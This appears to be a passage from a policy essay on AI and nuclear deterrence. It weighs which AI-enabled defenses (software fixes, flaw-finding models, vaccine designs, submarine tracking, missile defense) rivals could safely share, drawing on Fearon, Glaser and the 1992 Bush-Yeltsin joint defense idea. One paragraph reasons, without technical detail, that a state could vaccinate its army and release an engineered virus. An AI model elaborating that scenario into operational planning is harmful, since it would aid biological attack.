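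Losing this access would be much less dangerous for China than losing its nuclear deterrent. China would still have its nuclear weapons, and closing the access wouldn't let the United States destroy them. A country without nuclear weapons could have more to fear, because cyberattacks may be one of its few ways to hurt a stronger enemy. Fearon sees the larger danger in a country that can both remove every intruder from its own systems and disable its rival's military communications, because it could then fight a conventional war with a large advantage, at least for a while. Most of that danger comes from the attack on the rival's communications, so it is a poor reason to leave power stations vulnerable.

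A vaccine can also help an attacker. States have hesitated to use biological weapons partly because the disease might infect their own people. If a government secretly developed an engineered virus and a vaccine against it, it could vaccinate its soldiers or citizens and release the virus elsewhere. The vaccine would then protect the attacker from the consequences of attacking, as a missile defense does in Glaser's argument. Vaccinating a whole population would be hard to hide, but a government might be able to vaccinate its army under a pretext.

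### What rivals can safely share

A government deciding whether to share a defense with a rival can ask what the rival would lose if the government alone had it, and what the rival could do with it.

| Use of AI | Effect on a rival's ability to retaliate | Whether to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes for widely used software | Usually none, though they may close secret access | Yes. Developers already publish them for everyone |
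| A model that finds software flaws | It could help attack command systems | Share the fixes instead of the most capable model |
| Outbreak warnings and vaccine designs | None, unless a government plans to spread the disease | Yes, after checking that the details don't help someone make the pathogen |
| Air filters and germicidal lamps | None | Yes |
| Protection for nuclear command systems | It protects the owner's retaliation, not its cities | Share general methods but keep the details secret |
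| Tracking of submarines and mobile missiles | It weakens retaliation directly | No |
| Nationwide missile defense | It weakens retaliation if the defense is large enough | Only with strict limits on its size, or under joint control |

Submarine tracking is the kind of protection that a rival has most reason to fear, though governments may count it as defense because destroying a missile before launch also protects a city. Protecting a nuclear command system gives rivals less reason to fear each other. If American and Chinese leaders are both confident that their orders will get through, neither has to launch early or hand the decision to a machine.

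Sharing a defense is most useful when other countries would feel threatened if only one side had it. If every country has a vaccine, no government gains an advantage over the others in using the virus. Governments could agree in advance to publish vaccine designs and help one another manufacture them. Fearon points out that the United States and China also share an interest in keeping biological weapons away from terrorists, but he expects cooperation to be difficult because the same AI has so many peaceful uses.

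Sharing a missile defense takes far more trust. Reagan offered to share his, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him. In June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed to develop a jointly controlled system. *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (Savelyev, 1992) reported that three teams of experts were working on the idea but that the ABM Treaty was an obstacle. The two countries never built the system, even though they got along much better then than the United States does with either Russia or China now.
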